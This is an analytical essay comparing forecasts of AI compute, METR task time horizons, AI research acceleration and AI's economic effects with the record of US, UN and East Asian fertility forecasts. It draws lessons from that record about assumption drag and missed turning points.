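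The stock of chips has much less momentum than a population. People alive around 2000 will still make up a third of the population in 2050. When a stock of chips triples in a year, the chips from January make up a third of the total by December. Suppose a forecaster overestimated the chips added in 2026 by 43%, the same error as for births in the imaginary country. The total would be 27% too high after one year, compared with 9% after 20 years for the population.

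Forecasts more than a year ahead therefore depend less on existing chips than on the factories and buildings that will add to them. Dean assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that output would grow 1.65 times, based largely on suppliers' plans to expand chip packaging and memory production. Companies had also announced budgets for 2025, including $80 billion at Microsoft and $100 billion at Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power, and that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. A half-built data centre or power station is good evidence about next year's capacity, but it is less certain than the living people demographers count, because its owner can still delay or abandon it.

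Errors are also less likely to cancel out in AI forecasts than in population forecasts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's chips accounted for over 60% of it. A shortage at one supplier, a loss of confidence among investors or a surge in demand could affect all five owners at once. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold. A forecaster who extended that growth rate for two more years would have predicted additions nearly six times as large as the actual ones.

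### Forecasting the date of a capability

Most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, but no part of the date when AI crosses a capability threshold is already settled in this way. A forecast of a single date also has no other errors to offset a mistake. But the date may depend on inputs that grow steadily, which is the best argument that some AI timelines could be easier to forecast than they look.

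Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Suppose a forecaster knows only that some capability will need between 1 and 1,000 times the computing power used for training today. If fivefold growth continued, even the highest requirement would be met in just over four years, so great uncertainty about the requirement would leave a fairly narrow range of dates.

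That argument works only while growth stays fast. Dean expected limits on the production of wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to slow the growth of chip output to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With the same gains in efficiency, the combined growth would be about 1.7 times a year. If training computation grew at that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 13 years instead of four. Companies could keep training runs growing faster by giving them a larger share of their chips, but only for a while.

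How much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power also changes. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In November 2026, it also reported in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. The capacity measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which raw computing power leaves out. An accurate forecast of the number of chips would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

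AI could also speed up its own development, which would make past growth rates a poor guide. Dean expected companies to hand much of their AI research to AI systems by 2027. The forecasts of chip production and ownership are labelled "uncertain but informed" and depend little on that assumption. The forecasts of how companies would use the chips and how many AI researchers they could run on them depend heavily on it. Forecasters can use counts of chips and construction sites to predict computing power a year or two ahead, but not to determine whether AI will be able to do the research.

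## Fertility forecasts that extended the recent past

American demographers twice wrongly expected recent birth rates to continue. In the 1930s and 1940s they expected fertility to stay as low as it had been in the Depression, and missed the baby boom. They then missed the fall in fertility that followed the boom, because in the 1960s they expected its high birth rates to last.

### The missed baby boom

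American women were having about 2.2 children each in the mid-1930s. *Don't Panic*, by Stevenson, Clark and colleagues, explains that expert projections from that decade assumed fertility would stay roughly the same. But the total fertility rate climbed to about 3.7 in 1957, so a forecast of 2.2 for that year would have been 40% too low.

In late 1942, Warren Thompson and P. K. Whelpton of the Scripps Foundation in Ohio, the leading American forecasters of the time, projected the US population for April 1945. Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel (1947) compared the projections with the actual figures in *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975*. The highest projection was 137.7 million people, and the actual figure was 139.3 million. For children under 5, the highest projection was 12.0 million, 8% below the actual 13.1 million, even though the forecast was for less than three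 years ahead.

Whelpton and colleagues corrected the starting population but made only "relatively unimportant changes" to their assumptions about future fertility and mortality. They had good reasons to change so little. American birth rates had been falling since 1810, and the evidence pointed to birth control as the main cause. In a study of 1,977 couples in Indianapolis, about 90% had tried to plan the number and spacing of their children, and nothing suggested that couples would stop.

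The recent rise also had an explanation. Marriages become more common in prosperous times, and first births tend to follow about a year later. The marriage and first-birth rates had a correlation of 0.90 over the previous 25 years. The number of marriages per 1,000 women aged 17 to 29 rose from 69 in 1932 to 114 in 1942. The rate of first births had risen by nearly half by 1943, then fell 18% by 1945. It was reasonable to think that couples had caught up on weddings and births postponed during the Depression, and that the long decline would resume.

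The new forecasts for 1970 ranged from 152 million to 177 million people. The country passed 177 million in about 1959 and had 203 million people in 1970, so the highest forecast was 13% too low and the lowest 25% too low. The highest forecast for births between 1945 and 1950 was 15 million, but there were nearly 18 million. The Social Security Administration made four projections in 1946, and the actual population had passed the highest of them by 1950.

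By then the rise had already been under way since the mid-1930s, according to Works in Progress' *Understanding the baby boom*. It also reached much of Europe, which makes returning soldiers a poor explanation. When it began, the British social scientist Alexander Carr-Saunders was warning that fertility below replacement level would be very hard to raise again. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, from the start of that decade, the economist Joseph Davis still described a "wholly unexpected population upsurge."

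Age structure did not point to the baby boom either. The encyclopedia entry *Baby Boom, Post–World War II* notes that the parents of the 1950s and early 1960s came from the small generation of the 1930s. Population momentum would therefore have suggested fewer births.

### The missed fall

By the 1960s large families seemed normal. In 1967 the US Census Bureau published four projections, which assumed that women would eventually have between 2.45 and 3.35 children each. The total fertility rate fell to about 1.7 in 1976, so the lowest assumption was about 40% above that year's rate and the highest was nearly double it. Some women were only postponing births, which lowers the rate temporarily. But women who reached adulthood in the early 1970s ended up with about two children each, fewer than the bureau's lowest assumption.

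The four projections for 2000 ranged from 283 million to 361 million people, and the census counted 281 million. The highest was 28% too high. The lowest was within 1%, but only because immigration far above the bureau's assumption made up for a shortfall in births.

British forecasters made the same mistake. Fertility in Britain peaked at about 2.9 children per woman in 1964 and fell to about 1.7 by 1977. Official population projections peaked in 1965 and 1966, when people talked of needing a new Birmingham, a city of about 1.1 million, every year by the end of the century. In the 1990s the United Kingdom grew by about 220,000 people a year, a fifth of that number. Unexpected falls in fertility like this one largely explain Keilman's finding that national offices forecast too many young children.

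### Assumption drag

In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher coined the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping an assumption after it no longer fits the data. Some delay is unavoidable, because forecasters cannot tell a temporary fluctuation from a lasting change while it is happening.

Suppose a country's total fertility rate normally varies around its trend with a standard deviation of about 0.15, then begins to fall by 0.05 a year. After three years it has fallen by 0.15, which looks like ordinary variation. After six years it has fallen by 0.30, a gap that chance alone would produce in only about one year in 20. A demographer who waits for that much evidence will spend about six years publishing forecasts that are too high. A forecast made in the fifth year using the old rate starts 0.25 too high and, if the fall continues, is 1.0 too high 15 years later. Once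 the demographer accepts the fall, the next forecast starts from the right level and the errors shrink.

A more alert demographer could announce a change in trend whenever fertility differed from its trend by 0.15 or more. Using that rule, the demographer would detect the fall in about three years, but would raise a false alarm in nearly one year in three when the trend had not changed.

Mistaking a temporary change for a new trend can produce forecasts as bad as those from assumption drag. The US birth rate fell from 27.1 per 1,000 people in 1918 to 25.1 in 1919, after the war had taken millions of men away from home and influenza had swept the country. It recovered to 26.7 in 1920. A forecaster who had extended the 1919 drop in a straight line would have projected that American births would stop within 13 years.

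A good theory of why people have children might help forecasters tell a temporary fluctuation in fertility from a lasting change. In 1982 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz examined whether any of about a dozen theories had improved population forecasts, including theories based on economic development, education, urbanisation, income distribution and couples' stated intentions. Another was the Easterlin effect, the idea that people from small generations have better job prospects and therefore more children. Keyfitz concluded that the theories had not improved forecasts. Researchers had tested many of them extensively, but they worked only in some places and periods, depended heavily on conditions, or required a forecast of something else that was just as hard to predict.

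Whelpton's marriage statistics had the last of these problems. They predicted first births well one year ahead, but a forecast of first births in 1960 needed the marriage rate for 1959, which depended on the economy. Without a reliable theory, demographers mostly extend recent trends or assume that fertility will return to some long-run level, such as 2.1.

### How METR measures its trend

AI forecasters have no tested theory of capabilities either, and many of them extend the trend in METR's task time horizon. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones they complete (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. The set in use until November 2026 had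 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each model makes six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's length, α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. If t is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the model's 50% time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80% time horizon is about 26 minutes.

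The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which AI models usually finish much faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling gives a straight line. That line has become steeper with each version.

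| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months (210 days) |
| During 2025, original tasks | From 2023 | 165 days |
| January 2026, revised tasks | From 2023 | 131 days |
| November 2026, longer tasks added | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The first figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and the next two from *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The last is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's latest update.

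Much of the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came from the new tasks. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new task sets. A doubling on the old set corresponded to an increase of about 2.3-fold on the new one, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. That alone would cut a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, without any model getting better. Similarly, a new census can change the estimate of a country's past growth rate.

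But progress had also sped up on the original tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

### How the extrapolations have done

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR wrote that AI systems would be able to do many week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years, that is, until sometime between 2027 and 2029. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about one working week (40 hours) by November 2026. A strict extrapolation with a seven-month doubling time would have put the horizon at about 7 hours by then, which was more than 80% too low. It would have reached 40 hours in spring 2028, about 17 months late.

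An error of 17 months is modest for an AI timeline, and METR's forecast was far more useful than an assumption that progress would stop. But like the fertility forecasts of the 1940s, it extended a rate that was already out of date. METR mentioned signs of faster progress in 2024, but had data from only a few models.

Forecasters who expected a sudden change have also been wrong. Greenblatt thought time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of just over 2 hours. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that the data behind METR's exponential trend could also fit an S-shaped curve, with growth already slowing. Time horizons have since risen from about 5 hours to about 40.

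*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that ran into both problems within two months. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By March Cotra considered the January forecast much too low and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

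If the best models are now at about 40 hours, the January forecast was too low, though its range included that figure, and the March guess was too high. The year is not over, and METR's new tasks may not match the old ones closely. Cotra also had other evidence in March, such as AI agents that had written a C compiler. But the estimate for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, was too uncertain to show whether the trend had changed.

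### Whether to trust the line

The trend has held up under much criticism. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift a forecast date by a little over four months. Nguyen and Fithian also changed the statistical model but did not dispute the exponential growth.

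A close fit to past data is weaker evidence about the future than it seems. METR's original trend line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizons, but it was based on 15 leading models over about six years. Even a very long series may not reveal a coming reversal, since American birth rates had been falling for more than a century before the baby boom. METR prefers an exponential to an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown and because the two look alike in their early stages. That similarity also means the data cannot rule out an S-shaped curve.

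METR's trend is also least certain at its recent end, the part forecasters extend, because METR has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In March 2026 none of its roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. By Cotra's count, only 19 software tasks took more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that the times people need for most of them are estimates.

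Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth may have come from this flat stretch in difficulty, which cannot help later models.

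METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

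Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that the gap had grown since June, so the time horizon for real work may be growing more slowly than METR's trend. The data cover only two companies and a few months, but they are a good reason not to use METR's trend directly to forecast AI's effect on jobs.

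The line also depends on inputs that may not keep growing as fast. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, attributed the recent pace to companies devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share was too large to keep multiplying. The figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

### Two explanations for one acceleration

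In November 2026 AI forecasters were arguing over whether a recent change was temporary or the start of something larger, much the same question that Whelpton had faced in 1947. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

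A blogger offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on an index that combines many benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and nostalgebraist asked why that should not be the same one-off gain.

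The two explanations fit the past about equally well but lead to different forecasts. If AI research is speeding itself up, doubling times should keep getting shorter. If Anthropic made a one-time gain from a new training method, the faster pace may last only until that method stops producing improvements. Whelpton's explanation also fitted the data but led to the wrong forecast.

### What the fertility record implies about turning points

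The fertility record suggests that AI forecasters will be late to recognise a change in a trend and will make their largest errors just after it. The fact that a trend has held so far does little to help them predict when it will end. They can at least decide in advance how far new results must depart from the trend before they change their assumption, and use past errors in growth rates to set a wider forecast range.

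Two missed turns in American fertility are too few to show how often trends break, even in demography, so the record does not imply that METR's trend is about to change. Birth rates can rise or fall, within limits set by biology and family life, whereas the best available AI model rarely gets worse. A change in METR's trend would therefore normally mean faster or slower growth, and the clearest changes so far have been towards faster growth.

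AI forecasters also have less time to correct a mistake. After 25 years and a baby boom, Whelpton's highest forecast of the US population was only 13% too low. If a time horizon of 40 hours doubled every 3.6 months for two more years, it would grow to about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. If the doubling time went back to seven months, it would grow to about 430 hours, or 11 weeks.

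## Fertility forecasts that assumed a return to replacement level

Demographers who distrust the latest birth rates can choose a level they expect fertility to reach eventually and project a path to it. For much of its history, the UN chose replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman. A fixed target keeps forecasters from treating a temporary dip or surge as permanent, a mistake American demographers made before and after the baby boom. It also makes them slow to learn, because new birth data change only the start of the path.

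### How the UN's target moved

Until the 1990s, the UN's main projection generally assumed that fertility would reach about 2.1 children per woman, the replacement level, by falling in developing countries and recovering in rich ones. The assumed recovery became harder to defend with each revision. The economist Claudia Goldin notes in *Downside of Fertility* that birth rates in the United States and Europe have been below replacement since the mid-1970s.

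In 2002 the UN lowered the target to 1.85 children per woman and applied it to developing countries too. By 2008 it had also slowed the assumed recovery in countries below 1.85 to only 0.05 every five years, so the countries with the lowest fertility would still be short of the target in 2050. The 2010 revision, the first to use a statistical model for fertility, went back to 2.1 as the long-run average for countries whose fertility had finished declining. In 2012 the UN gave each country its own long-run level, estimated from both that country's past and the experience of other countries.

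The projection depends on which other countries the model is fitted to. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (2023) cites a 2013 study in which international experts thought fertility was unlikely to converge on 2.1 worldwide. The 2023 paper proposes fitting a UN-style model for Puerto Rico to low-fertility countries alone. Most of the countries whose fertility had fallen very low and then risen were in Europe, so a model fitted to them will project a rise in East Asia as well.

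A simple version of the pull towards a target is:

next year's TFR = this year's TFR + k × (target − this year's TFR)

With k at 0.02, a fertility rate of 1.3 children per woman and a target of 2.1, the rate rises by 0.016 in the first year, or 2% of the gap. Closing half the gap takes about 34 years.

The table below applies simplified versions of the UN's successive rules, starting from the actual 2010 fertility rates (1.39 in Japan and 1.23 in South Korea). The results are illustrations, not the UN's published projections. The actual 2023 rates come from The Manila Times (2024).

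| Rule, starting in 2010 | Japan 2023 | South Korea 2023 | Japan 2050 | South Korea 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| Up 0.05 every five years, to 1.85 at most (like the 2008 revision) | 1.52 | 1.36 | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| Pull towards 2.1 (like the 2010 revision) | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.78 | 1.71 |
| Pull towards a national level, set at 1.5 for both (like later revisions) | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.38 |
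| Actual | 1.20 | 0.72 | – | – |

Every rule overestimates fertility in both countries. With a target of 2.1, the forecast for 2023 is about 30% too high for Japan and twice the actual rate for South Korea. The target caused less of this error than critics sometimes suggest. The main failure over the 13 years was missing a further fall in fertility. A forecaster who assumed no change would still have been 0.51 births per woman too high for South Korea, and the pull towards 2.1 adds another 0.20. For Japan, the two parts of the error are about equal.

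The fertility target matters more in longer forecasts. If replacement level is 2.1, a population with a TFR of 1.8 has 14% fewer births in each generation, and after three generations births fall to 63% of their original number. With a TFR of 1.3, they fall to 24%. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a recovery from 1.3 to 1.8 may be only slightly wrong about the total population in 2040 but badly wrong about it in 2120.

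### Why demographers expected a recovery

One good reason was that postponed births lower the TFR temporarily. When women start having children later, births that would have happened this year happen in a later one, and the rate drops even if every woman ends up with as many children as before. In 1998 John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a correction, which demographers apply separately to first births, second births and so on:

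adjusted TFR = TFR ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the number of years by which the average age of women giving birth rises each year. If that age rises by 0.1 years annually and the TFR is 1.8, the adjusted rate is 2.0. The TFR should return to 2.0 once women stop postponing births.

Some countries did recover. Sweden's TFR rose from about 1.5 in 1999 to almost 2.0 in 2010. Even Japan's went from 1.26 in 2005 to 1.45 in 2015, so for a decade the UN's path for Japan looked about right.

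Surveys also suggested that people wanted more children than they were having. *Desired Fertility Is Too Low to Avoid Depopulation*, an opinion article in The American Spectator, cites a survey by the UN Population Fund and YouGov in which respondents wanted about two children on average. Of the respondents over 50, 31% had fewer children than they had wanted and 12% had more. Americans want 2.5 children on average, but the US fertility rate is 1.6.

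Economic development was another reason to expect fertility to recover. Fertility falls as poor countries develop, but among the most developed countries the relationship flattens or even turns upward, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Six Myths and Truths About Fertility in the West*. Very low fertility might therefore be a temporary stage, lasting until work and family life become easier to combine. Rich East Asian countries were already an exception to this pattern.

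None of these arguments is a reason to expect 2.1 in particular. That rate would keep a population constant, but couples have no reason to aim for it.

### What happened after 2010

Sweden's TFR fell back to about 1.4 by 2024. Finland's was 1.87 in 2010, and the Population Council's *Beyond Lowest-Low Fertility* now puts it at 1.28. Both countries support working parents generously, so these declines are evidence against the idea that such support returns fertility to a stable higher level. The Population Council also notes that the lowest rates have fallen much further. In 2000, every country with "lowest-low" fertility (1.3 or less) had a rate of at least 1.13, whereas Macao's is now 0.66.

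Postponement cannot explain rates this low. If South Korean women were going to have two children each, a TFR of 0.72 would require r to be 0.64, meaning that the average age at birth would rise by more than six years every decade. With a more realistic r of 0.15, the adjusted rate is 0.85. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that South Korea's TFR has begun to rise, to around 0.8. At the pace of the past two years, it would take about 12 more years to reach 1.3.

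Revista IDEES's *El descens mundial de la fecunditat* gives several reasons for East Asia's low fertility. Few couples have children outside marriage, parents spend heavily on their children's education, and women are expected to do most of the work at home. These conditions could change, but a low birth rate doesn't automatically change them. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, but Aris reports that the country's total fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025. It might have fallen further without the incentives.

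Fertility also fell below replacement level in developing countries. Mexico's rate fell from about seven children per woman in 1970 to about two in 2014 and 1.6 by 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Thailand's rate fell from 6.3 in 1950 to 2.5 in 1985 and 1.3 in 2022, according to estimates in Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*.

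Since 1986, proponents of the "second demographic transition" have argued that changing values would keep birth rates below replacement in most societies. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Second Demographic Transition Is Here* describes a review by Ron Lesthaeghe, which found that the theory had held up well over 35 years. Lesthaeghe was reviewing a theory he helped originate, but it did predict the direction of fertility better than the UN's target of 2.1 children per woman.

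In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, fertility fell towards replacement level more slowly than forecasters expected. In Kenya, for example, national surveys found 4.7 children per woman in 1998 and 4.9 in 2003. In its 2012 revision, the UN raised its estimates of recent fertility by more than 5% in 15 high-fertility countries in the region. Largely as a result, its projection of the world population in 2100 rose from 10.1 billion to 10.9 billion. Lowering every country's projected fertility in response to East Asia's record would have made the error in Africa worse.

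### Is humanity already below replacement?

The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), whose forecast of a 9 billion peak appeared in an earlier section, challenge the UN's assumptions in *Terra Incognita*. They argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, for the first time in history, and that no economic force will push fertility back up. The paper came out in August and has been a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper since September.

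The economists' statistical model separates each country's fertility since 1950 into a component shared by all countries and a national trend. The shared component peaked in 1978. They conclude that national trends, nearly all downward, now drive the decline in fertility, and that the decline has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women.

However, different national trends could still share a cause. If better access to contraception, for example, reached countries at different times and speeds, it could appear in the model as many separate declines. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen discussed the paper and suggested birth control as an explanation, with long delays between its invention and people's real ability to use it.

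To estimate current fertility, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compared the UN's figures with newer birth records. Aris reports that 37 countries had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Births fell short in 33 of the 37, so the errors were not random. But these figures imply that the UN projected only about 18 million births in those countries, out of roughly 130 million worldwide. The evidence is much weaker for most of the world's births, especially those in Africa.

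The claim about replacement rests on a small difference. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on the paper, gives the UN's world TFR for 2026 as 2.23 and the economists' estimate as 2.19 at most. The economists put global replacement level at about 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries and the ratio of boys to girls at birth varies. They warn that the margin of error may be larger than the gap, and that the exact year matters little. Fernández-Villaverde has elsewhere dated the crossing to 2023, in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, and to 2025, in the magazine essay *The Luxury of Children* (2026).

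Part of the disagreement with the UN comes from using different thresholds. The UN expects the world rate to reach 2.1 in the late 2040s, about two decades after the economists' crossing date. On the UN's path, fertility falls by roughly 0.006 a year, so it would pass 2.2, the economists' threshold, in about 2031. With the same threshold, the two forecasts differ by about five years.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think none of the usual explanations fits the pattern of falling fertility, and conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself". On their account, in an economy of large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is a large burden and people lose little by having none. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in couples' decisions can move the average a long way. Suppose that of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three.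 They average 1.8. If those numbers change to 25, 30, 35 and 10, the average falls to 1.3.

The economists still have to assume future fertility levels, and they choose them largely by judgement. They expect the total fertility rate (TFR) to stay near 1 in East Asia, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and hold near 1.5 in Northern Europe, with perhaps 1.8 in very religious societies. Like the UN, they assume fertility will level off, but at lower rates. Colombia's TFR was 1.01 in 2025, so even for Latin America they are assuming a small rebound as women stop postponing births.

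*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) also distinguishes the yearly fertility rate from the number of children each generation of women ends up having. The second number determines whether a population replaces itself, but nobody knows it until the women are past childbearing age. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick cite Geruso and Spears as reaching a similar view, that fertility will recover somewhat as women have the children they postponed, but will rise little further without a large change in society.

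An essay in Asia Times called the rebounds in existing projections "a little bit ridiculous" when drawn on a graph. That criticism is fair when the projected rebound reaches 2.1 children per woman, but less fair when it is a modest rise from South Korea's present rate, which, if it lasted, would be the lowest any sizeable country has sustained. The record gives forecasters good reason to stop assuming a return to replacement level, but little reason to be confident in any other number.

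### AI forecasts with a built-in resting point

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from where each forecaster assumes growth will settle. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The calculation is short:

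share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu got the 4.6% by taking the tasks AI could affect, about a fifth of the total, and assuming firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them within ten years. He estimated the cost saving from experiments with early AI tools. The formula gives a one-time gain in the level of productivity, so growth returns to its old rate once firms have adopted AI.

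The result is only as accurate as the two inputs. If AI took on 30% of tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give 15% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year, though the formula is less reliable for changes that large. AI systems have improved greatly since the experiments that Acemoglu used, so keeping the 2024 inputs today would be assumption drag.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed that growth would eventually return to its ordinary rate. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), it forecast that AI would make US output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The extra growth peaks in the early 2030s, then nearly disappears as AI runs out of new tasks to take over. This resembles a fertility forecast in which the birth rate returns to an assumed long-run level.

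Economic growth has returned to its long-run rate more reliably than fertility has returned to replacement level. US output per person has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years, through electrification and the spread of computers. But that growth has depended on a rising population. Charles Jones, a growth economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, points out that growth models typically assumed a growing or at least constant population, because more people produce more new ideas. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about births, growth without AI may settle well below 2%, and forecasters will need a lower baseline for measuring AI's effect.

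Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy removed the resting point. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers whether world output could grow by 30% a year or more this century, and concludes that it plausibly could if AI can replace human workers across the economy. Today a firm that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to use them. If machines can do all the work, that limit goes, and output grows at about this rate:

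growth = share of output invested × (output ÷ value of machines) − wear

If the world invests 25% of its output, machines are worth three years of output, and 5% of them wear out each year, the economy grows 3.3% a year, which is not explosive. If machines instead produced their own value in a year, growth would be 20%. Full automation therefore isn't enough for explosive growth unless the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce.

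Research could make them cheaper, and Davidson's argument relies heavily on this feedback. A larger economy can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make the economy larger still. Suppose output takes 20 years to double and every later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before. The doublings take 20 years, 14 years, 9.8 years and so on, and they total less than 67 years however many there are. Output would become infinite within that time, which is impossible, so limits on energy, materials or something else must stop the process at some level that the model cannot predict.

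In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment buys more computing power, which lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Growth can become explosive because, in the model, some amount of computing is enough to automate every task. If people instead always had to do the tasks that take up 10% of today's work, and every product needed those tasks, moving all workers into them could raise output only tenfold, even with infinitely fast machines. Spread over 20 years, that is still 12% growth a year, after which growth would slow.

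| Forecast | Result | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity at most 0.66% higher after ten years | AI affects 4.6% of tasks and saves 14.4% of their cost |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | AI runs out of new tasks to take over |
| Davidson | Growth of 30% a year or more is plausible this century | AI can replace workers, including researchers |
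| GATE | Growth can become explosive | Enough computing power can automate every task |

### What the first economic data can decide

In July 2026, hundreds of economists acknowledged that they could foresee little of AI's effects. One of them, Anton Korinek, compared the situation to "driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026). The figures published since then rule out only the most extreme forecasts of AI's effects by now.

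AI use has spread widely but not deeply. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. If those daily users gave AI a tenth of their tasks, AI would do 1.6% of all tasks, below Acemoglu's 4.6%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

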